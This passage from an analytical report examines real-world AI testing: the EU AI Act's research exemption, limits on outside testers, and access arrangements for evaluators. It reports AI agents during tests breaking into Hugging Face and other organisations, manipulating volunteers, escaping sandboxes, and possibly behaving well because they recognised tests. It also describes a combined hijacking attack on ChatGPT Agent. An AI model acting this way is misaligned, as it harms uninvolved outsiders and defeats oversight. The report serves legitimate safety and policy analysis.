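OpenAI's first statement said the agents were trying to obtain the benchmark's solutions, and Fortune (2026) repeated this in July. Wijk and colleagues changed this accepted explanation of the attack when they found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring. A developer who trusted the first explanation might have hidden the answers more carefully without addressing the agents' main motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to trace such behaviour back to training and to assess the planned repairs, which could take weeks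 or months.

### Realistic tests with less risk to outsiders

The AISI case is the best argument for testing under live conditions. An imitation network normally contains no volunteer programmers for an agent to deceive, and AISI had never seen agents try to manipulate real people before. The attack on Hugging Face is a weaker argument because the agents had already exchanged messages and got online during training, so OpenAI could have learned of the danger from its own records. At Irregular, the agents used basic techniques that a sealed test could have measured equally well. Using real targets mainly added information about whether a model stops once it realises they are real.

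The testers learned this by putting other people at risk. ChatGPT's users could at least stop using the flattering version, but Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer had no part in the tests and could not refuse. A test that exposes strangers to an attack needs a stronger justification than one that exposes the tester's own equipment, especially when the tester could have learned the same thing in a closed environment.

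Irregular says testers can't fully assess a model's cyber abilities without internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. This is plausible for tasks that require an agent to download tools or look things up. But an agent that needs to download a program doesn't need to message its developers. AISI is building network controls that would let its testers allow downloads without also allowing messages.

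Testers could also run the agent in an isolated replica of the outside world, with imitation websites and invented colleagues. OpenAI's later test of attacks on infrastructure suggests that testers can safely study a known failure this way. Discovering a new kind of failure is harder, because the designers have to include whatever the agent might misuse before they know what that is.

A replica also makes the results harder to interpret. If an agent attacks an imitation company, it may be dangerous, or it may have correctly concluded that nobody would be hurt. Conversely, in one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 found evidence that it was on the real internet but convinced itself to treat everything as a simulation. AISI's agents did have real internet access, but AISI still cannot say for certain when they recognised that their actions were real.

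Developers of chat products can release a model in stages. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI proposed a phase in which volunteers would try a new version and could describe what bothered them instead of clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Like contest participants, these volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and their comments matter only if they can delay the release. OpenAI has committed to blocking a launch on such evidence even when the A/B test results look good.

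Consent is less useful in tests of agents. A volunteer can accept the risk of receiving bad advice, but she can't accept a risk for a stranger her agent contacts. Testers would need permission from the owner of every system the agent can reach. They could get that for a closed network of volunteers' machines, but not for the open internet.

Supervisors can stop a test that goes wrong if they notice in time. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its security alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. In both cases, earlier detection would have helped far more than a quicker response. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The malicious package in Anthropic's test was online for only about an hour but ran on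 15 systems, so half an hour could be too long unless the network blocks the agent's most dangerous actions.

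## The EU AI Act's research exemption and its limit on real-world testing

EU law also requires consent, supervision and a way to stop the test when developers try unfinished high-risk AI systems on real people. The AI Act exempts most research but not real-world testing, a limit that the open-source coalition opposed in 2023. How much testing this restricts depends on what counts as real-world testing, and on whether a researcher who puts a free demo online has placed a product on the market.

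### How the sentence became law

The heaviest duties in the Commission's original proposal applied to high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added two research exemptions. According to EleutherAI and its co-signatories, one covered systems designed and used for scientific research, and the other covered all research and development on AI systems. They welcomed the Council's draft because it would have allowed limited demos for research.

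Parliament's draft also exempted research but added that "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by this exemption." The coalition acknowledged that Parliament wanted to avoid a loophole. Without such a sentence, a company could let employers use an unfinished recruitment system on thousands of applicants and call it research, and the applicants would lose the Act's protection when the system was least reliable.

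The coalition proposed combining the Council's approach with an amended version of Parliament's, so that researchers could do limited testing in real-world conditions. It wanted demos to be well documented and transparent, but did not suggest how many people could take part, how long a test could last or who would supervise it. Without such limits, the company with the recruitment system could have used the coalition's exemption too.

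The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), combines the drafts differently. Article 2(6) exempts systems built for science, much as the Council wanted. Article 2(8) exempts research before release and ends with Parliament's sentence almost word for word. But legislators also allowed real-world tests, subject to the time limit and official approval that the coalition's proposal lacked.

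### What the exemptions cover

Both exemptions depend on two legal terms, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A developer places a system on the market by supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. It puts a system into service, commercially or not, by supplying it directly to the organisation that will use it, or by starting to use it itself, for the system's intended purpose.

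Article 2(6) exempts a system or model from the Act if its developers built it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also covers companies developing products, but only until the product is placed on the market or put into service. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The limit on real-world testing applies only to the exemption in Article 2(8). On a plain reading, a system meant only for scientific research therefore stays outside the Act even when people outside a laboratory use it. But the purpose must be "solely" scientific, and a university that shares a project with a company may have trouble showing that nobody intends to make a product.

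Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The tester must be collecting reliable data and checking whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Most of the red-teaming experiments and user trials described earlier would probably not count under this definition, even if they had taken place in the EU. A repeat of the British medical trial with people who were actually ill would be much closer to it.

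The sentence also has little effect on outsiders who test a finished product. Article 2(8) applies to work before release, but an academic who questions ChatGPT through an ordinary account is using a product already on the market. OpenAI's terms of use restrict her more than this part of the Act does.

The sentence removes an exemption but does not ban real-world testing. The developer has to comply with whatever the rest of the Act requires of that kind of system, which is a great deal for a recruitment system but almost nothing for a program that suggests chess moves.

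### The conditions for a test on real people

Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes in which a public authority supervises the development of a new system under an agreed plan. They differ from the sealed computer environments used in cybersecurity tests, and they can include tests on real people. Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith face no fines under the Act, though they remain liable for any damage.

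Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows providers and prospective providers of high-risk systems to run real-world tests outside a sandbox before release. The provider must first submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may go ahead, unless national law requires an explicit decision.

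The provider must also register the test. The European Union's *Annex IX* (2024) requires, among other details, the system's intended purpose, a summary of the plan, and contact details for the provider and any organisation using the system in the test. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, though the provider can extend it by another six months after explaining why to the authority. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider must report any serious incident and fix the problem at once or, failing that, suspend or end the test.

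Article 61 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires testers to get participants' consent after telling them the test's purpose, its expected duration, any inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can refuse, or withdraw later, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and under Article 60 they can demand the deletion of their data. Police may test a system without consent if seeking it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm participants, and the testers must delete participants' data afterwards.

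These conditions resemble the rules for medical trials and have a similar drawback. People who agree to a test may differ from those who refuse, and an applicant who knows that a program will rank her may rewrite her CV to suit it. The results then describe informed volunteers rather than everyone the system will later assess. That seems acceptable for a system that can keep people from getting a job, because the alternative is to experiment on applicants without telling them.

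Article 60's conditions would probably not have prevented the attacks by AI agents in 2026. Those agents were not being tested for a use on the Act's high-risk list, and their testers intended them to attack imitation targets. The strangers the agents reached needed protection at least as much as job applicants do, but Article 60 protects people only when the provider plans to test a high-risk system on them.

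### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left Articles 2(6), 2(8), 3(57) and 61 unchanged, so the disputed sentence remains in the Act. The main changes for testers concern dates and the range of products they can test.

| Rule | 2024 Act | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
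| Start of duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that providers can test under Article 60 | Listed high-risk uses | Listed uses and products such as medical devices |

The AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act, may now also set up a sandbox for the whole EU. It would serve systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the general-purpose model they are built on. Small firms get priority.

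A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as cars, aircraft and, since the same reform, machinery. Member states that allow these tests must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it, and each test needs a plan agreed with the authorities.

The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the time limit, but it need not require that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A practical reason for this omission is that nobody can undo a car's braking. As a result, the tests that could cause the most physical harm lack a safeguard that applies to tests of recruitment software, though they remain subject to product-safety law.

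Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, but under the new dates the main duties for recruitment systems start only in December 2027. On a plain reading, a company can release such a system before then without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but would need a plan, approval and consent to test it formally under Article 60. A system already on the market when the duties start must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. Until the duties start, the Act gives companies little reason to test before release, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

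The reform also affects the red-teaming of image generators. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, if that is their purpose or they lack adequate safeguards against it. Developers must account for foreseeable misuse, so they have a strong reason to attack their own safeguards. Under the regulation's recitals, the ban on abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence for it. The recitals contain no similar passage on intimate images of adults, but testers can use photographs of volunteers because the ban doesn't cover images made with consent.

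### Is a free demo a product?

Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers can lose their exemption just by publishing their work. A model with a user interface is an AI system, so a web demo is one too. Under the Act, a free download or online service can count as a supply to the market. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) stops applying once the system is placed on the market. A researcher who uploads a high-risk system could therefore become a provider with the same duties as a company.

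The exemption for open-source software would not help her, because it excludes high-risk systems. She would need a risk management system, technical documentation, and records of how she chose and handled her data, and would have to maintain them all after publication. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million, and using a prohibited practice up to €35 million. For large companies, the maximum can be higher because it also depends on turnover. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, which may include state universities.

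This argument depends on the words "in the course of a commercial activity", since a supply that isn't commercial doesn't place anything on the market. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, recommends deciding whether a supply is commercial case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies a product, what kind of product it is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. A university lab that posts one demo alongside a paper and earns nothing from it has a good case that its supply isn't commercial either.

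Wernick and Meding consider this reading too narrow. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, that it names public authorities among possible providers, and that many high-risk uses are in government. They argue that the Act would miss much of what it was written to regulate if "commercial" excluded public bodies. They therefore take "commercial" to include professional activity in general.

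But the Act can reach public bodies even if "commercial" is read narrowly. A benefits agency that builds its own system and uses it to decide claims has put it into service, which requires no commercial activity. The narrow reading would therefore leave fewer gaps than Wernick and Meding suggest. It would mainly exempt systems that are published but neither sold nor used on anyone, such as many academic demos.

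The Commission's statements support researchers but do not settle the question. Wernick and Meding quote its assurance that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system "is marketed or put into operation". According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's guidelines on banned practices apply the same cutoff and repeat the exception for real-world tests. Neither source makes clear whether a free academic demo counts as marketed.

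Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* notes that stakeholders have asked the Commission for practical guidance on both research exemptions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* names pre-clinical research and product development as areas where they particularly want it. Demos are a simpler case, and a few sentences from the Commission on when academic publication counts as commercial would remove much of the doubt.

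Until then, Wernick and Meding see three possible ways to reduce the risk, none of them certain to work. A researcher could state that the system is intended only for research, or restrict its use through a licence. But a general-purpose model limited to research use would lose the advantages of open-source status. Third, the researcher could publish the weights without an interface, because the high-risk duties apply to systems rather than models.

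This third option would reduce interactive access, because a cautious lab would release the files but drop the web page that lets a cardiologist or a job applicant try the system. The coalition feared roughly this outcome, but here the direct cause would be uncertainty about what counts as commercial. The sentence about real-world testing would contribute only indirectly.

### A demo that captions images

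Suppose a university lab trains a model to describe photographs and puts it on a web page where anyone can upload a picture. Adding the page makes the model an AI system, but describing pictures is neither a banned practice nor on the list of high-risk uses. The system would be high-risk if it were meant to infer people's feelings from their faces, though under the Act's recitals, merely noting that someone is smiling doesn't count as inferring feelings.

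Even if the demo counted as real-world testing, Article 60 would not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems, so the lab would need no testing plan, approval or registration. If the lab counts as a provider, Article 50 may require it to tell visitors they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark the captions as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. If the demo exists solely for research and Article 2(6) applies, the lab has neither duty. Data protection law covers photographs of identifiable people either way.

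The captioning model could also fall under the rules for general-purpose models, but probably only if it is large. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough threshold of 10²³ calculations during training, combined with the ability to generate text or images. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, this gives 6 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 0.6% of the threshold. A lab that lightly retrains somebody else's larger model would not normally become responsible for that model, because the guidelines set the threshold for retraining at a third of the compute used to train the original.

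Developers of general-purpose models above the threshold must provide documentation and a summary of the training data, though some requirements are relaxed for open-source releases. The strictest duties are presumed to apply from 10²⁵ training calculations, far more than most universities could afford. Developers at that level must carry out and document adversarial testing. A separate code of practice covers outside evaluators' access. Recital 109 excludes people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models, although recitals are not binding.

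### A demo that ranks job applicants

Suppose the same lab builds a system that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The law firm Osborne Clarke lists recruitment among the high-risk uses for which duties begin on 2 December 2027. A system built for a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a minor task, unless it profiles people. Ranking applicants by suitability almost certainly counts as profiling.

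The lab can test the system on invented CVs without any duties under the Act, because this is pre-release research in a simulated environment. It can hire people to attack the system by writing CVs that trick it into ranking them highly. It can also pay recruiters to work with the system on an invented vacancy and measure whether they choose better candidates. The lab can therefore still do much of the interactive testing that would expose weaknesses.

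A public demo is harder to classify. A lab that built a CV-ranking system only to study bias, and lets visitors upload CVs to see how the ranking changes, can rely on Article 2(6) and argue that the demo is not commercial. On Wernick and Meding's reading, publishing the demo could still make the lab a provider, with the full set of duties from December 2027. A small company could also use the page to choose real employees, even if the lab forbids it. The lab could lower this risk by offering only invented CVs for visitors to edit, which would still let them discover that changing a name changes the rank.

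The law is much clearer if an employer uses the ranking for a real vacancy. This is a real-world test, so the lab has to follow Article 60 or join a sandbox. Each applicant must consent freely, which is difficult when the employer asking for consent is also the one offering the job. Applicants who refuse need an equal chance through another route, or they will be disadvantaged for refusing.

The system's decisions are also hard to reverse once the job has gone to someone else. The safest design is to let recruiters choose as usual, run the ranking without showing it to them, and compare the two afterwards. That protects the applicants, but it doesn't show how recruiters behave when they can see the ranking. In the medical trial, people given good advice often failed to use it. To measure this, the lab could show recruiters the ranking and have a second group review the rejected applicants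 before anyone makes an offer.

The difference between the two demos comes from the Act's design. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe the high-risk category as limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The coalition objected generally to a clause on real-world testing, but the clause seriously affects only a minority of systems.

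### How far the coalition's fear has come true

There is no evidence so far that the Act has harmed research. Wernick and Meding argue at length that it threatens academic publishing, but they name no researcher who withheld a demo because of it and no university that paid a fine. They also note that there is no case law and think research organisations are unlikely to be an enforcement priority.

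The lack of cases is weak reassurance. Nobody can have broken the high-risk duties yet, because they start in December 2027, and Article 60 has applied for barely two months. A lab that quietly drops a demo on a lawyer's advice leaves no public record. Outsiders also cannot easily count the approved tests, because only the authorities can see a test's registration unless the provider agrees to make it public.

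Wernick and Meding put the chance that the Act will influence research above 50%. They draw an analogy with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which caused difficulties for medical research that became apparent only gradually. But "influence" could mean anything from an extra form to an abandoned project, so the estimate is little help in predicting how many demos will disappear. The GDPR also applies to nearly every study that uses personal data, whereas the AI Act's heavier duties affect far fewer projects.

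The coalition's warning that the clause would "significantly impede research and development" therefore looks exaggerated for most demos and most red-teaming. The coalition was right that the clause would make some tests slower and more expensive, but mainly tests where a system's mistakes could harm people's health or make them lose a job. The greater risk to harmless demos is that university lawyers will advise against them because the Commission has not made clear what counts as commercial.

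## What company and government restrictions have cost outside testers

The EU AI Act does not regulate most outside testers of finished products, but their access depends on companies, which can close their accounts, retire the models they are studying, or decline to let them test new ones before release. In 2026 the US government also began deciding who could use certain models. Most of these restrictions have a stated reason, often a good one, but hardly anyone has measured how much they have hindered research.

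### Terms of service and account bans

A red-teamer has to ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent to find out whether it will explain, and her message looks the same as one from someone planning an attack. Terms of service usually forbid such requests, so the provider can suspend her account and might take legal action.

In 2024 a group of researchers who had tested commercial AI systems argued that these rules discourage good-faith testing. They reported that some researchers feared being banned or sued if they ran such tests or published the results. Some companies had programmes that gave selected researchers access, but the group considered these an inadequate substitute for independent research because they were underfunded, admitted too narrow a range of people and were not independent of the companies' interests.

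This testimony from people who test AI systems establishes that the fear exists, but not how many tests it has prevented. Projects that testers dropped after reading the terms of service are very hard to find, unlike published jailbreaks, which anyone can count.

A ban in the middle of a test weakens what the tester can conclude. Suppose she plans 1,000 prompts and the provider suspends her after 200, with no failures. By the 3/n rule, her upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%, instead of the 0.3% she would have reached if all 1,000 had passed. The remaining prompts may have been the most hostile, so the 200 results could make the system look safer than it is.

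The group proposed a "safe harbour" with a legal and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises to shield public-interest safety research from legal reprisal. The technical part protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Testers need both because they can't continue their work without access to their accounts, even if the company has promised not to sue them.

The technical part is harder to provide. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would make the same claim. The company could check identities and research plans in advance, but then it would be choosing its own testers, which was one of the group's complaints about the existing programmes. An outside body such as a university could do the checking instead, though it would need staff and some way to take responsibility for the people it approved.

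AI developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release and not to retaliate against them for their tests or findings. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. These promises protect evaluators whom a company has admitted, but do little for others, such as a student testing a model through a personal account.

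Bug bounties have the same limit, since Anthropic turned away about half of the people who applied to attack its filters.

### The copyright exemption

American researchers also tried to reduce the legal risk through copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers worried that getting past a model's safeguards might count as circumvention. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems.

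AI researchers sought an exemption from Section 1201, the anti-hacking provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), but did not get one. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter found that the harms the researchers described came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from Section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. NTIA, a US telecommunications advisory agency that the office must consult, had supported an exemption for their research.

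IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said that the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", though some of the researchers' opponents might read it as a verdict on their work. Perlmutter's reasoning suggests that the exemption would have achieved little. It could have removed one legal threat, but a company could still have closed an account under its own terms. On that view, the researchers lost less than headlines suggested, and a voluntary safe harbour would help them more than a change in copyright law. They can ask again in the next round, due in 2027.

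### Withdrawn models

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a model that wrote computer code. Many published studies had used Codex, and without it nobody could rerun their experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that research had come to depend on a private company's product. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could keep using Codex through its research access programme.

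When Codex went offline, people could no longer check the results of papers that had used it, or test whether a new method beat it on the same questions. The loss was smaller than researchers first feared, since OpenAI made an exception for them. It is one of the better-documented losses because the affected papers name the model they used.

Companies now tend to give more warning before retiring a model. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and in November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of all such models for as long as the company exists. Sixty days is enough time to finish an experiment, but the notice doesn't help a reader who wants to check the result two years later. The stored weights would help that reader only if Anthropic provided access to them, which the commitment does not require.

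Providers have a practical reason to retire models, since each one they keep online takes up hardware and staff time. Bringing an old model back for a few days a year would take less of both than keeping it online, and would let researchers repeat earlier tests. If a model's weights can be downloaded, researchers can keep testing it after the provider retires it, as long as somebody keeps a copy and the software to run it.

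### A week to test a new model

The most important tests often take place before release, when a developer can still delay a model or strengthen its safeguards. Outsiders can take part only by invitation. Charnock and colleagues found that invited evaluators usually got black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to run their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluators had about a week.

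Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations. Testers could be much more likely to find a weakness in four weeks than in one. Suppose five testers each work 40 hours a week, and a particular weakness takes an average of 500 working hours to find. If discoveries come at random at a constant rate, the team has a 33% chance of finding it in one week and an 80% chance in four. The one-week chance is probably lower in practice, because testers spend part of the first week setting up. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail.

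This is plausible, but it is still a prediction. To measure the loss, a developer would have to give one team a week with a model and a similar team four weeks with the same model, then compare what they found.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo raised the concern that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company's full evaluation reports and transcripts could help outsiders work out whether a model behaved well for that reason. More time without that information might only have produced more of the same ambiguous results.

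The Code also requires "appropriate" access but does not define it in technical terms. It says the standard may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Inputs and outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and models with low risk |
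| AL2, "state of the art" | Some internals | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | All internals, including retraining | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

Black-box access, the lowest level in this scheme, can offer considerably more than a customer's account. It may include a model without refusal training, the option to switch off the model's filters, and the model's written reasoning. A tester can then find out whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the information or because a safeguard blocked the answer.

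The information a company shares also affects how well outsiders can test its systems. With minimal disclosure, an evaluator might receive the system prompt and a yes-or-no statement about the company's own results. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With comprehensive disclosure, METR could have read the internal reports and looked for mistakes in them.

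The levels are the researchers' interpretation of the Code, not the Commission's, and the researchers expect the standards to change. The levels are still useful because a company that had to name one would find it harder to exaggerate how much access it gave. "We gave outside experts access" can describe anything from a week with a chat window to a month with the model's weights.

### Why companies limit access

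Companies have reasons to restrict outside testers' access. An evaluator given a model without refusal training could use it to plan a cyberattack. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. People who test for several companies may also carry one company's methods to another, even without copying files.

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and list precautions that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where auditors read documents under supervision. METR (2026) describes its own precautions, which include sorting what developers tell it into six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only to a small internal group, so that staff can't reveal in conversation information they were never given. These measures are sensible, but the description comes from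 METR itself, which has an interest in reassuring the companies that invite it.

Staff time is a more ordinary obstacle, because someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the weeks before a launch. The model may also change during a 20-day evaluation, so the evaluators end up testing a version that no customer will use. A standard contract and one employee responsible for outside evaluators would save some staff time, but the model could still change.

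The survey evidence on these arrangements comes mainly from companies. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers which outside organisations had tested their models. OpenAI said they included the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research, and that the testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. These answers show who was invited, but companies are poorly placed to judge whether the testers had enough time or what they could not examine. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of researchers about this, including those refused access.

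There is better evidence of what cooperation can achieve. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's experts understand how the product worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two ordinary software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them.

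CAISI then combined these with an attack that hijacked the agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where she was logged in. Testing the model alone would have missed this. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether testers without early access would have found it, but they would have started with less knowledge.

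### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Mythos 5 was the more capable at hacking and had a restricted release, while Fable 5 was the public version and had additional safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying.

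The government was worried because a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration had uncovered only a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

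Both sides could be right about the facts, because a jailbreak can be real without being universal. The important question is whether this one gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic says it did not, but the company was losing business and had a commercial reason to say so. Anthropic also says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Neither side has explained what changed before the department lifted the order on 30 June, so outsiders can't tell whether the interruption made the model safer.

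Anthropic began restoring Fable on 1 July. The documented loss to testers was nearly three weeks without the model, which affected foreign researchers and Americans alike. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back only for vetted organisations in the United States. Anthropic had never planned to release Mythos 5 publicly, so an independent tester abroad was hardly worse off than before.

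The incident could also make companies more cautious about testing. A developer that loses its best product for three weeks after a partner reports a jailbreak has a reason to let fewer partners look for jailbreaks. There is no sign of this yet, and Anthropic later gave METR more access than before. But a government that wants people to report weaknesses should explain which ones will lead to a shutdown.

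Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI warned that such limits "should not become the long-term default". The public later got access, and FAR.AI included both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in its comparison of jailbreak costs, so the restrictions delayed independent testing of these two models but did not prevent it.

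A short delay can be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can use the model. It also means the first outside opinions come from organisations the government or the developer has chosen. A serious fault may stay hidden until the wider release if only someone with unusual expertise, such as a doctor or a speaker of a minority language, would notice it.

### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

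Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the UK government's AI Security Institute access to it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access.

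The institute's own tests had already shown Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions, but it lost the chance to repeat those tests on Mythos 5.1 before launch and see whether Anthropic had reduced this behaviour. American organisations did test Mythos 5.1, but they could not easily replace a team that already had the earlier results and the same imitation networks.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an official says the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and calls this the policy for every new frontier model. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before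 its release that same month, so the policy was either newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

Reports also differ about why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic pointed to the model's restriction to US organisations, while LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to a White House request. Either way, the institute could do little, because its access depends on voluntary agreements.

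By 12 October the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The interruption lasted only weeks, but it showed that even a well-funded, reputable government tester can lose access without doing anything wrong.

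Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, the same month it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests at Irregular. This was the best-justified restriction of 2026, because the harm had already happened and the people at risk had never agreed to take part. After similar accidents, OpenAI said it wanted independent laboratories to be able to keep testing its models rigorously and safely. Companies can require sealed networks and live monitoring, and then let testing resume.

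### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that it would bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The agreements vary widely in subject and terms.

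| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; the scope of a further study is not settled |
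| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements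 over time.

METR had asked for more in a proposal published in October, which described a broad search for misaligned behaviour and said investigators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was narrower. A detailed study of the largest training run could still find a serious problem, but it can't show whether other runs had the same one. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI the same week, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. METR would not be able to determine whether that is true under its current assignment.

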